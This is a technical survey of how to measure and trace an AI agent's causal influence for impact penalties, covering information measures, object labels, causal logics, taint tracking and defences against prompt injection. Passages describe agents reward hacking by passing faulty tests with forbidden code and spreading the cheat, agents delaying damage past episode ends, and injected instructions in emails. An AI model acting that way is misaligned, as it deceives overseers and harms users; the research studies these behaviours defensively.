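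Arrow strength partly solves the power-cut problem. Janzing and colleagues show that the arrows from a variable with one bit of entropy have a total strength of $n$ bits if $n$ other variables copy it. If the diagram has a separate arrow from the button to each home, the power cut scores a million bits. But if the diagram includes the substation, the agent's own arrow leads only there and has a strength of 1 bit. The million bits are on the arrows from the substation to the homes, so the designer must look beyond the agent's own arrow to count them.

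One could also measure what the people in those homes lose. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines how an assistant that helps one person can reduce a bystander's influence over future states. In a power cut, every household loses control of its lights, so the total loss grows with the number of homes. This measure also removes the incentive to destroy the vase, if its owner wants to use it. But it captures harm to people's options rather than change itself, and it again requires a comparison with what they would otherwise have had.

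The vase objection is the most serious for a penalty because it follows from the purpose of empowerment. At the button, empowerment is 0.53 bits whether or not the agent presses it. The agent can reduce its score only by moving away from the button or disabling it.

Some researchers replace the maximum with the average over what the agent does. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) defines this "effective empowerment" as the average conditional mutual information between actions and later states. The paper cites a result that, if the rewards for different states are uniformly distributed, effective empowerment sets a minimum for the average reward an agent can earn. Penalizing effective empowerment would therefore remove a guarantee of competence. It would also bring back the problem of the agent that always presses.

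### Estimating bits in large state spaces

All these measures require probabilities that a designer must estimate from data, and the worst errors understate the agent's influence. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (Bateman, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that predict what a robot's camera will record after a given action. When the training data consisted of successful demonstrations, the networks tended to predict success whatever the action. An expert does nearly the same thing in the same situation every time, so a network can predict the outcome from the situation alone.

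Bateman and colleagues prove that this limit comes from the data. They measure how much a model's predictions improve when it receives the action as an input, and show that the improvement can't exceed the conditional mutual information between action and next state in the data, so a larger network doesn't help. They therefore had the robot collect transitions in which the outcome revealed the action. When they added 500 episodes of this data to 3,000 demonstrations, the model's predictions of the robot's hand became as responsive to the robot's actions as those of a model trained on 300,000 expert episodes.

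A designer who estimates influence from the logs of a well-trained agent would face the same limit. A model that ignores actions predicts the same outcome for all of them, so the estimated influence and the penalty are both close to zero. The designer can fix this by letting the agent try unusual actions, preferably in a simulator, because trying them with real vases causes the damage that the penalty is meant to prevent.

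The estimates are difficult even with suitable data. Bateman and colleagues had to estimate how likely each action was, given the states before and after it, and update the estimate as new data arrived. Because states have many more dimensions than actions, the two parts of their reward differed so much in scale that training became unstable. They solved this by standardizing both parts, which is reasonable for exploration, but a standardized score is no longer in bits and so isn't comparable between environments.

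Transfer entropy can also be infinite, which more data can't fix. *The problem of infinite information flow* (Bian and Bollt, 2025) proves that if a deterministic rule calculates a continuous variable from its causes, the transfer entropy from a cause is typically either zero or infinite. One rule in the paper adds the numbers $u$ and $v$ and keeps the fractional part, and another multiplies the sum by 100 first. The transfer entropy from $u$ is infinite for both, even though the second rule should let less information through because it scrambles small differences in $u$. Adding random noise makes the values finite, but in the family of rules for which the paper calculates them, they depend only on the amount of noise and not on the rule.

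Their solution is to divide the range of each variable into cells of width $\Delta$. For rules of this kind, with evenly distributed inputs, the information is then about

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\Delta} - \log_2 d,$$

where $d$ is the factor by which the rule stretches small differences. With cells of width 0.001, this gives about 10 bits for plain addition and 3.3 bits for the scrambled version. Bian and Bollt offer the general formula as a conjecture, which their numerical tests support. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) makes the related point that empowerment is finite only with a stated resolution or a model of the noise.

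The choice of resolution affects what the penalty discourages. If a robot arm can place a box at any millimetre along a one-metre table, its influence on the box's position is up to 10 bits, while its influence on whether a vase breaks is at most 1 bit. The harmless choice of where to put the box can therefore score ten times as much as the choice of whether to break the vase. Halving the cell width adds another bit to the box's score and leaves the vase's unchanged. Measuring impact in joules also wrongly ranks sliding a box above breaking a vase.

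### Production or dependence

The table gives the scores of three agents that can press the button. One presses at random half the time. Another presses exactly when an indicator lamp is lit, which is also half the time. The third always presses.

| Measure (bits per decision) | At random | When the lamp is lit | Always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional mutual information, agent's own policy | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
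| Causal action influence, uniform policy | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Arrow strength | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Intrinsic contribution | 0.67 or 0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Empowerment over one step | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Divergence from not pressing | 1.27 | 1.27 | 2.54 |

The agent that always presses opens the door most often, but only the divergence from not pressing gives it the highest score. Every other measure either does not depend on how often the agent presses or gives that agent a score of zero.

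None of these measures satisfies Hall's thesis that causation is intrinsic to the process. A single button press sends the same current through the same wire whatever the agent does on other days, but its score depends on what the agent does on those days, or on a list of alternatives that the designer wrote. Information flow, arrow strength, causal action influence and empowerment all measure how the outcome varies with the action, so they are graded forms of dependence. Transfer entropy doesn't measure this dependence, because it can be positive where no influence is possible.

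Cases with backup causes confirm this. Janzing and colleagues describe a sender that transmits one bit along several wires to a receiver, which takes the value carried by most of them. With three wires, cutting any one changes nothing, so each wire has a strength of zero, although the three together have a strength of 1 bit. Suzy's throw is like one of these wires. In Yablo's version of the story, the breaking would be the same without her throw, so any measure that compares outcomes assigns the throw zero bits.

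Two of the measures each share a feature with production. Arrow strength is local because it depends only on how an effect responds to its direct causes and on how those causes vary together, so a designer can apply it to each link in a chain. Intrinsic contribution traces information to its origin, as Collier's theory does for particular pieces of information. But production is transitive, so a messenger who delivers a fatal order helps to produce the death, whereas intrinsic contribution assigns the messenger zero.

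The most useful result for a production measure is whether the causal action influence score is zero, which doesn't depend on the actions the agent tends to take. Leaving aside backup causes and estimation errors, a score of zero means that no available action could have changed the object in that step, so the designer can ignore the object for that step. A positive score means only that some action could have changed it. When a robot arm hovers beside a vase, the score is positive but the contact log is empty, and a production measure has to use the log.

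## Tracing influence from object to object

Damage from an agent's actions often reaches objects the agent never touched, which a log of its contacts would leave out. To trace this influence, a program can label everything the agent touches and pass the label on whenever a labelled object affects another one. The agent then loses reward for changes in labelled objects.

### Passing on the label

The engineer first splits the state into separate objects and writes $s^j_t$ for the state of object $j$ at time $t$. At the start, only the agent's own body has the label. At every step, some test determines which objects affected which, and the program records $B^{(t)}_{ij} = 1$ if object $i$ affected object $j$ between $t$ and $t+1$. The set $L$ of labelled objects then grows to

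$$L_{t+1} = L_t \cup \{\, j : B^{(t)}_{ij} = 1 \text{ for some } i \in L_t \,\}, \qquad L_0 = \{\text{agent}\}.$$

The penalty for the step adds up the changes in all labelled objects other than the agent:

$$\sum_{j \in L_{t+1},\; j \neq \text{agent}} c_j(s^j_t, s^j_{t+1}).$$

The label determines only which objects' changes count. The designer chooses the cost $c_j$. For a vase, it could be 1 when the vase goes from intact to broken and 0 otherwise.

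In this version, the label moves by at most one object per step. If a ball can hit a second ball and the second can hit a third within one step, the engineer needs shorter steps or a log that records the order of the contacts.

In *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025) compute something very similar, but use it to choose which past episodes a robot should learn from. They copy the list of objects for every time step, draw an arrow for each interaction, and add an arrow from each object to its copy at the next step. If a path leads from an action to the target object, the agent had some control over that object. The labelled objects are the ones that such a path reaches. The path resembles Dowe's thread of processes and interactions, except that "affects" replaces the exchange of a conserved quantity.

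The method needs objects that keep their identity from one step to the next. In *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020) assume a fixed number of known objects and leave cases where the number changes to future work. A breaking vase violates this assumption because one object becomes thirty, so the program needs a rule that fragments inherit the vase's label.

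A robot with only a camera must first find the objects and then work out which affects which. *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (2026) learns causal structure from images. On two test tasks, it scored only 0.242 and 0.276 on a measure of how well it recovers the true connections, where 1 is perfect. In a more controlled task, it recovered every connection after experimenting on the scene, whereas the same number of additional passive observations left six connections without a direction. The direction matters because a label should pass from the hand to the vase, but not from the vase to the table it was already standing on.

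### A vase on a conveyor belt

A vase stands next to a moving belt. At step 1, the agent puts the vase on the belt and turns to something else. The belt carries the vase during steps 2 and 3, and the vase drops off the end and breaks at step 4. The table compares the label with a stepwise inaction baseline that uses only the state immediately after each action. Both penalties count only broken vases.

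| Step | What happens | If the agent had done nothing at this step | Baseline penalty | Label penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent puts the vase on the belt | Vase stays on the table, intact | 0 | 0, but the vase gets the label |
| 2 | Belt carries the vase | The same | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Belt carries the vase | The same | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Vase breaks | The same | 0 | 1 |

By step 4, the vase breaks whether or not the agent acts, so comparison with the baseline doesn't detect the breakage, but the label does because the vase still has it from step 1.

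Defenders of baselines can reply that Krakovna and colleagues' penalty also simulates both states forward with the agent doing nothing. When the simulations start from step 1, the vase breaks in one and stays on the table in the other. The agent therefore receives the penalty at that step, so the belt example alone is not a reason to prefer labels.

The simulation requires a model that can predict where the belt leads, while the label requires only a record of what happened. But the label penalizes the agent only once the damage occurs, so if the training episode ends after step 3, the penalty is zero, and an agent could learn to delay the damage until after the episode ends. If a passer-by takes the vase off the belt at step 3, the label penalty is correctly zero, whereas the simulation has already penalized the agent unless its model predicted the rescue.

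The label produces a different error if the vase was on the belt from the beginning and the agent only wipes some dust off it at step 2. The vase gets the label and the agent receives a penalty for the breakage, although wiping did not cause it. Both simulations end with a broken vase, so the baseline penalty is zero. The vase also touches the belt, which touches everything else on it, so without some limit the label soon spreads to every object in the room.

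### Detecting an interaction

In a simulator, the simplest test of influence is the contact report. It needs no training, and researchers use it as the correct answer when they evaluate other methods. But it includes contacts that change almost nothing, and it omits influence at a distance. When a robot presses a kettle's switch, the report links the finger to the switch but not the switch to the water, so the engineer has to add that link by hand.

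A cruder test uses distance. For two tasks in which a robot arm pushes or slides objects, Pitis and colleagues treated objects as independent if they were more than 10 cm apart. This worked in both tasks, even though the objects moved differently. They wanted to create additional training data by recombining parts of different episodes that had not affected one another, so wrongly assuming an influence only reduced the amount of data they could create. If the same rule determined when a label passed from one object to another, the agent would be held responsible for every vase it came within 10 cm of.

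Pitis and colleagues also tried to learn the interactions. They observe that a diagram of every possible effect is nearly useless. Over a whole game of billiards, any ball might hit any other, so the diagram connects them all, but at any particular moment most balls don't affect one another. A local causal model keeps only the connections that are active in the current region of states. To find them, they trained a transformer, a type of neural network, to predict the next state. Each layer assigns attention weights, which determine how much each object's representation draws on the others. Multiplying the weights of successive layers gives an estimate of which objects affected which. Agents learned faster with these estimates than without them, but noticeably more slowly than with the true connections from the simulator.

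*Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual formal definitions of actual causation, which one could use instead, count far too many things as causes. In its example, a pusher at position 49 moves a block from 50 to 52 while an obstacle lies behind the block at 20. The obstacle counts as a cause of the block's movement because the block would have stopped if the obstacle had been in front of it. By the same reasoning, an obstacle three million metres away would also be a cause.

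Their remedy is to divide the possible states into regions where the outcome depends only on certain objects. An object can be a cause only in regions where the outcome depends on it, and the division must keep the number of such objects as small as possible overall. In a tiny version with 12 states, this rule makes the obstacle a cause only in the two states where it is directly in the way. For larger problems, they train two networks together, in a method called JACI. The first network, $h$, selects the objects that matter in state $s$, and the second, $f$, predicts the outcome $y$ from those objects alone. Training minimizes

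$$\sum_{s} \Big( |h(s)| + \beta\, \big\| f(s, h(s)) - y \big\| \Big),$$

where $|h(s)|$ is the number of selected objects and $\beta$ sets the weight of prediction errors. JACI misidentified causes in 13% of cases in a pushing task and 3.6% in a simplified version of the video game Breakout. A test they credit to Pitis and colleagues, which gives an object random states and checks whether the predicted outcome varies, was wrong in 41% and 35%. Random states can put a distant obstacle in front of the block, so this test has the same problem as the usual definitions. JACI has a weakness of its own: without careful tuning, it can settle on selecting every object or none.

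The 2025 method of Chuck, Feng and colleagues asks a simpler question: would object $j$ have moved differently if object $i$ had not been there? They train a network to predict the next state with any chosen objects missing, and count an interaction if the observed result is sufficiently less likely without $i$:

$$\log p(s'_j \mid s) - \log p(s'_j \mid s \text{ without } i) > \varepsilon.$$

The table gives the percentage of answers that disagreed with the simulator's contacts. Half of the test cases contained an interaction, so guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Chuck and colleagues attribute the attention method to Pitis and colleagues.

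| Environment | Removing the object | JACI | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two colliding shapes | 4.5 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Six colliding shapes | 7.4 | 30.6 | 18.4 |
| Air hockey | 11.3 | 16.9 | 39.8 |
| Robot arm pushing a block | 5.1 | 6.2 | 43.7 |
| Kitchen | 7.2 | 19.7 | 21.8 |

The removal test was the most accurate in every row, but it was wrong about 25% of the time on artificial data where six variables could influence the outcome at once.

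Even a 5% error rate is high for a label that is never removed. If a detector wrongly reports an interaction for an untouched object in 5% of steps, and these errors are independent, the object has about an even chance of being labeled within 14 steps. Chuck and colleagues warn that errors accumulate along a path, and in some tasks they limit chains to length three, including the action. That limit is reasonable for selecting training episodes, but a penalty that used it would miss the end of any longer chain.

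More recent detectors have the same difficulty. *Causal Process Models* (2025) learns a diagram of pushes among three objects, where only a heavier object can push a lighter one. When a push occurred, most of its predicted arrows had the right direction, but its precision over all time steps was lower because it also reported pushes when there were none. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests each pair of objects using conditional mutual information, much as causal action influence does, but with another object in place of the agent's action.

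The removal test also relies on a baseline, though only for one object and one step, so it shares a weakness of the mark theory. If two robot arms hold up a vase and either could hold it alone, removing one arm changes nothing, and the test finds that neither arm affects the vase. The contact report lists both arms. In a simulator, the engineer should therefore start from contacts, discard those that exchange negligible energy or momentum, and use a learned detector only for links such as the kettle's wiring.

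### Working back from the outcome

Labels follow influence forwards from the agent, but logicians have developed methods that work backwards from an outcome through the actions that led to it. Most of these methods use the situation calculus, a formal language in which every change results from a named action and a situation is the list of actions so far. To use it, an engineer has to write down when each action is possible and what it changes.

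Batusov and Soutchanski proposed a definition of an achievement cause in this language in 2018. It begins with the action that made the outcome true for good. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, call this the primary cause. If $\varphi$ is the outcome, $\sigma$ the whole history and $s_a$ the situation just before action $a$, then $a$ is the primary cause if and only if

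$$\neg \varphi[s_a] \;\wedge\; \forall s' \big( do(a, s_a) \le s' \le \sigma \;\rightarrow\; \varphi[s'] \big).$$

In words, $\varphi$ was false before $a$, and true in every situation from the end of $a$ to the end of the history. The method then looks for the action that achieved the conditions $a$ needed to be possible and to have this effect. It repeats this until no earlier action is needed.

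If we treat the vase's fall from the belt as an action, the fall at step 4 is the primary cause of the breakage. The vase could fall only because the agent had put it on the belt at step 1, so the method traces the breakage back to the agent. If the agent had only wiped the vase, the method would leave out the wiping, because the vase could have fallen without it. A designer could therefore use the label to find damage the agent may have caused, then trace each case backwards and remove those in which the agent's action played no part.

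The backward method can't replace the label, because it must be given an outcome to explain. It can also produce chains that nobody would want to penalize. In an example from Khan and colleagues, the cooling system of a power plant fails, someone repairs it, and it fails again. The second failure is the primary cause of the system being out of order at the end. The repair is also a cause, because only a working system can fail, and so is the first failure, because it made the repair possible. The chain leaves out only the radiation measurements that someone took in between. An agent that lost reward for every action in such a chain would learn not to repair anything.

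The original method also can't explain outcomes that arrive gradually. In a continuous version of the power plant example, the core heats up by 35 degrees per second if a pipe has ruptured, 55 if the cooling has failed, and 100 if both have happened. The temperature can pass a danger level between two actions, so no action itself makes the outcome true. Khan and colleagues give two definitions that extend the primary cause to such cases, and prove that they agree. The second tests a cause by removing it, along with any actions whose effect it pre-empted, and checking that the outcome no longer follows. For Suzy and Billy, this means removing both throws, which is close to the comparison that Hall's analysis of production needed.

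Definitions in this field differ on how long a causal chain should be. In one example from *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025), Batusov and Soutchanski's method returns two actions, picking up an object and then dropping it, whereas the paper's definition adds a third, picking up another object. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) covers actions with uncertain results and checks whether an action was a cause in each possible course of events. *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality* (2019) describes maintenance causes, which remove threats to an outcome that already exists. An agent that stops someone from mending a broken vase would be a maintenance cause of its staying broken. The label penalty is zero in that case because the vase doesn't change.

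### Paths through people and other agents

Suppose the agent asks a person to put the vase on the belt, and the person does. If the label stops at the person, the agent can avoid the penalty by having people do the damage. If the label passes through the person in full, the agent is penalized for everything the person changes for the rest of the day, helpful or not. The agent can then reduce its penalty by avoiding people, or even by keeping them from doing anything.

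The third option is to split the responsibility, which requires a way to measure how much of an effect went through the other person. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, do this for a simulated hospital where an AI system recommends treatments for sepsis and a clinician can override them. They take a case in which the treatment failed and consider a different recommendation that the AI could have made. The calculation uses three courses of events:

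1. The AI makes the different recommendation, and both it and the clinician respond naturally from then on.
2. Everything happens as it actually did.
3. The AI acts as it actually did, but the clinician takes the later actions from the first course of events.

The effect that passes through the clinician is the probability of success in the third course of events minus the probability in the second, and the latter is zero because the treatment failed. In the simulation, a parameter for the clinician's trust in the AI determined how often the clinician overrode the AI. Even at a fairly high trust level of 0.6, much of the AI's influence went through the clinician. Among the AI's alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8, close to 40% had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In those cases, a label that didn't trace influence past the clinician would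 miss most of it.

A second paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), gives a rule for the split:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{effect through later decisions} - \text{reverse effect through the state}.$$

The last term is the change in the outcome if all later decisions were those that would follow the alternative action, but that action had no direct effect on the environment. It is usually negative when the action helps, so subtracting it adds to the total. In one sepsis case, overriding the AI at step 10 would have led to success with 82% probability. Of this effect, 45.6% came from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and 54.4% from the change in the patient's condition. The Shapley value then divides the first part between the AI and the clinician by averaging what each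 adds over all the orders in which they could be included.

A designer could use these shares to reduce the penalty for effects that other agents helped to produce. But each share depends on what would have happened after a different action, which is the kind of comparison the label was meant to avoid. Observations alone are also not enough to calculate the effects, so Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that chance factors push each variable in a consistent direction along a known ordering of its values. When they deliberately used a wrong ordering in a test with known answers, the error was often large.

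The designer should also check that a person really could have intervened before reducing the agent's share for that reason. Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield, in *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals*, describe an alarm that goes off when there is no longer time to react. In an ordinary causal model, setting "the human aborts" to true prevents the accident, which makes it look as if the human let it happen. They accept such an alternative only if the human could have carried it out through a sequence of actions, given what the human could see and was allowed to do, and the time and means available. If the agent puts the vase on the belt a second before it reaches the end, a bystander's failure to catch it shouldn't reduce the agent's penalty.

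Researchers can measure this kind of influence by experimenting on software agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test, which they could pass only by writing code that the instructions forbade. Agents in teams could open a shared file of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

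Stopping the label at the next agent would hide most of this, even though each agent had its own instructions not to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Stopping the label at a reviewer would also be unsafe. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the file still cheated. The label also has to pass to an agent when it reads the file, not only when it copies something, because every agent that cheated in the first experiment wrote original code.

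But passing the label on in full would blame the first cheater for too much. When Vaid raised the number of accepted cheats in the file from none to one, cheating rose from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra, and from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1. If we subtract the cheating that would have happened anyway, the first cheater's share of each later cheat is about 54%, 71% and 90%, respectively. Passing the label on in full would also penalize honest agents, since seeing six teammates fail without cheating raised cheating from 0% to 14%.

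These shares depend on the other agents as much as on the first cheater. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat, but only 12 did when an honest agent had posted a warning, and 2 after a second warning. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The label would reach Claude too, but because Claude didn't cheat, the first agent would receive no penalty for the same act that brings a large penalty among other models.

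## Tracing the agent's influence through software

Software agents mostly change data that other programs read later, as Vaid's agents did through their shared file. Energy doesn't measure these changes, because a command that deletes a company's database can draw about as much power as one that prints a greeting. Information in files isn't conserved. When a program copies a file, the original loses nothing, so copying isn't the kind of exchange that Dowe's theory requires. But a computer can record every read and write, so an engineer can follow the data itself.

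Suppose an online shop lets an agent edit its configuration. The agent changes one line so that customers get a reminder about an unpaid invoice after 14 days instead of 30. At night, a build job reads the configuration and packs it with the program into 60 files. The mail service restarts with the new files, checks all 10,000 customers, and sends reminders to 400 of them. Of those 400, 150 are more than 30 days late and would have received a reminder anyway. The service also sends 600 order confirmations that night, which don't depend on the changed line.

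### Labels on running data

Dynamic taint tracking attaches labels to data while a program runs. As *Cipherfix* (2022) explains, the engineer chooses the sources, whose data receive a label, and the sinks, where the tracker checks for labels. A taint policy determines how each instruction passes labels on. The labels are in shadow memory, a parallel store that usually has an entry for every byte of data. If a program computes $c = a + b$, for example, a typical policy gives the result the labels of both inputs:

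$$L(c) = L(a) \cup L(b).$$

A policy that labels too much data overtaints, and one that labels too little undertaints.

Some trackers store only one bit per byte, which records whether the agent influenced that byte. A penalty also needs to know which action influenced it, and tracking such detailed labels can be slow. *The Taint Rabbit* (2020), which presents a faster method, measured an overhead of 237 times normal execution for an older tracker with flexible labels. Even detailed labels don't record the path the influence took. *Scalable and Cost-effective Data Flow Analysis for Distributed Software* (2023) contrasts them with methods that compute the whole chain of dependencies between a source and a sink. A designer needs that chain to see who else contributed.

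A taint label resembles the mark in Salmon's theory, but it persists only because the tracker rewrites it after every instruction, whereas a scratch on a billiard ball persists by itself. The label is more like the red color of a moving spot of light that stays red only while someone carries a red filter alongside it. If the policy has no rule for some operation, the label disappears even though the influence continues. *Mystra* (2026) notes that labels don't survive external storage without explicit rules to carry them across. In the shop, the label could vanish when the agent saves the configuration file.

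Software can also carry marks that meet Salmon's condition. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) add a random string to text that an agent reads. If the string turns up in an email the agent sends later, it almost certainly came from that text. The string persists without further intervention, but only where it is copied, so a language model that summarizes the text may leave it out. In a benchmark with 200 real flows, the string was the main evidence for only 15.

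### Flows that copy nothing

In an explicit flow, a program copies data or computes new data from it, as when the build job copies the agent's line into the package. In an implicit flow, data determines which branch of the program runs. For example, the mail service sends a reminder if a customer is late by more days than the limit in the configuration. The reminder's text comes from a template and the customer's record, so the number 14 appears nowhere in it. A tracker that follows only explicit flows therefore labels none of the 400 emails.

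This happens in ordinary programs too. *Neutaint* (2019) gives an example from TinyXML, a small program that reads XML files, where a value depends on the input only through a branch, so most trackers lose the label.

The usual remedy is a second label, $pc$, for the program's current position (its "program counter"). When the program enters a branch, the tracker adds the label of the condition to $pc$, and everything the program writes inside the branch receives it:

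$$L(x) = L(\text{data}) \cup pc.$$

*SPA* (2026) does this for the plans of language-model agents. If a plan loops over a list of emails, every step inside the loop inherits the list's label, because the list determines how often the steps run.

Many security tools nevertheless ignore implicit flows. *Mystra* does so partly because earlier work measured a 36.7-fold overhead from tracking them. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (Pradel, 2019) found that tracking them also causes label creep, in which labels spread to more and more data, and that simple taint tracking was enough for most of the security problems it studied. These results only weakly support ignoring implicit flows in an impact penalty, because agents often affect the world through settings and decisions.

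Some implicit flows leave nothing to label. The agent's line also helped decide that 9,600 customers would get no reminder, but the program wrote nothing in those cases. Pradel calls such flows hidden and found no evidence that tracking them reveals security problems that other methods miss. *Finding Tizen security bugs through whole-system static analysis* (2015) reports that methods that only observe a running program cannot detect all implicit flows. This gap is serious for a penalty because if the agent had raised the limit to 60 days, the main effect would have been that more customers got no reminder. Deletions and disabled checks also leave no data to follow.

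### Lattices and noninterference

Dorothy Denning gave these rules a general form in 1976. In her model, every object $x$ that holds information, such as a file or a variable, belongs to a security class $L(x)$. The classes form a lattice, meaning they are partially ordered and any two have a least upper bound, called their join and written $\sqcup$. Data computed from $a$ and $b$ belongs to the class $L(a) \sqcup L(b)$ and may flow only to objects whose class is at least as high.

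The classes can stand for secrecy, trust or something else. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one lattice in which a label is the set of people who may have written to a document. If Alice and Bob may have written to one document, and Bob and Carol to another, all three may have contributed to a text that combines the two, so the join of the labels is their union. Similarly, a file's impact label can be the set of the agent's actions that may have influenced it. Such labels never shrink as data moves on, which matches Hall's thesis that production is transitive.

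The formal guarantee behind such labels is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. In the summary by the research institute SRI, one part of a system doesn't interfere with another if none of its actions can influence what the other part later sees. Van der Meyden (2012), in *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference*, calls the original definition purge-based. One deletes all the actions of the first part from the history and checks whether the second part would still see the same outputs. If $A$ is the agent, $B$ is everyone else and $\alpha$ is the history, the condition is

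$$\text{out}_B(\alpha) = \text{out}_B(\text{purge}_A(\alpha)).$$

This is the inaction baseline with a deviation of zero, so noninterference is a condition about dependence.

The labels and the purge test can give different results. Suppose a scheduled script would have written the same line an hour after the agent did, but before the build job ran. The same emails would have gone out without the agent's edit, so by the purge test the agent doesn't interfere with the customers. The label still records that the build job read the agent's line. This is a software version of the Suzy and Billy case, and the label gives the same result as a production theory.

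Security theorists have also found the relation between causation and information flow difficult. McLean argues in *Security Models and Information Flow* that nondeducibility, one rival to noninterference, concerns information that two parties share rather than information that flows between them. McLean's own model is based on flow, but treating causal factors properly in it was still "very tricky".

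### Provenance graphs

Labelling every byte on a whole computer is usually too slow, so engineers often record events between larger units. *ProGQL* (2025) defines a provenance graph as one whose nodes include processes (running programs) and files, and whose edges are events, such as a process creating a file. The events come from the operating system's log.

*SPARSE* (2024) uses a simple rule to connect them. Let $e_1$ be an event from $u_1$ to $v_1$ at time $t_1$, and $e_2$ an event from $u_2$ to $v_2$ at time $t_2$. Then there is a dependence between them if

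$$v_1 = u_2 \quad \text{and} \quad t_1 < t_2.$$

The rule links whatever goes into a process or file to whatever later comes out, regardless of what happened in between. A long-running program therefore connects everything it has read to everything it writes afterwards. In one attack that *SPARSE* examines, following the rule backwards from an alert produced about 200,000 edges. A filter for suspicious activity reduced them to about 27, but an impact penalty can't use that filter because most side effects don't look like attacks.

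The closest existing tool to an outward label is the one that Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, built into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It starts with a label on the agent's process and has four rules:

1. A new process inherits the label of the process that started it.
2. A file inherits the label of a process that writes to it.
3. A process inherits the label of a file that it reads.
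4. When a process ends, the process that started it inherits its label.

Cui and colleagues tested the rules on a chain much like the one in the shop. An agent's script wrote a temporary configuration file and renamed it, and an independent monitoring script later read it. Langfuse, a tool that records what the agent's own application reports, could not follow the chain past the file. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs of each version on each of two computers, and slowed the test workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. In one run, it linked the agent to a program that read such a file tens of seconds after the agent's main work had ended.

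The tool doesn't yet follow network connections or direct channels between processes, so it would not label the shop's emails. It also loses a file's label when the computer restarts or removes the file's record from memory, which could happen before a nightly build. The fourth rule can label too much, because the job scheduler inherits the label when the build job ends and passes it to every job it starts afterward.

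The kernel can identify the process that changed a file, but not which of the agent's decisions led to the change. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) matches the agent's reported commands with processes that start at about the same time. It adds a link only if exactly one process fits, and marks the link as inferred and non-causal. It correctly added no link when several processes fitted, but it could link a command to the wrong process when the right one was missing from the record. Collecting the data added median overheads of between 62% and 409% on three workloads.

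*Agent libOS* (2026) also distinguishes a record from a causal claim. Its system stores explicit links from a model's output to the tool, system call and resource involved, but the paper does not claim that these links show causation in the sense of meaning or intent. It contrasts them with AttriGuard, a method that replays an agent's run with changes to infer what led to a tool call. The stored links are closer to causal production, while the replays test causal dependence. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) reports that no benchmark in its catalogue tests the whole chain, so it is hard to say how complete such records are.

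### Information-flow control for language-model agents

Security researchers already use labels to protect agents from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or a web page that the agent reads. In FIDES, the system of Costa and colleagues, everything in the agent's conversation has a label, and the model's answer inherits the join of them all. When the agent calls a tool $f$, the result and all the stored data that the tool writes receive the label

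$$\ell = \ell_f \sqcup \bigsqcup_{i} \ell_i \sqcup \bigsqcup_{x \in R(f)} \tau(x),$$

where $\ell_f$ is the label of the decision to call the tool, $\ell_i$ that of its $i$-th argument, and $\tau(x)$ that of each stored item $x$ in the set $R(f)$ that the tool may read. Before each call, a policy checks the labels. It might refuse a bank transfer, for example, if untrusted text influenced the decision to make it.

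With these rules alone, one untrusted email would cause the rest of the conversation to be labeled untrusted. FIDES therefore puts the email's text in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name. A second model without access to tools can answer questions about the text. The system can restrict each answer to yes or no, so that it gives the main model at most 1 bit of untrusted information.

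CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues also published in 2025, separates the work more strictly. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), one of its successors, one model turns the user's request into a short program, and another extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. A policy then allows or refuses each tool call.

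Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated applications. The table compares it with a basic agent that keeps everything in one conversation. The attack counts leave out cases the researchers judged harmless or misclassified, and the other columns give the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
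|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with policy | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no policy | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with policy | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

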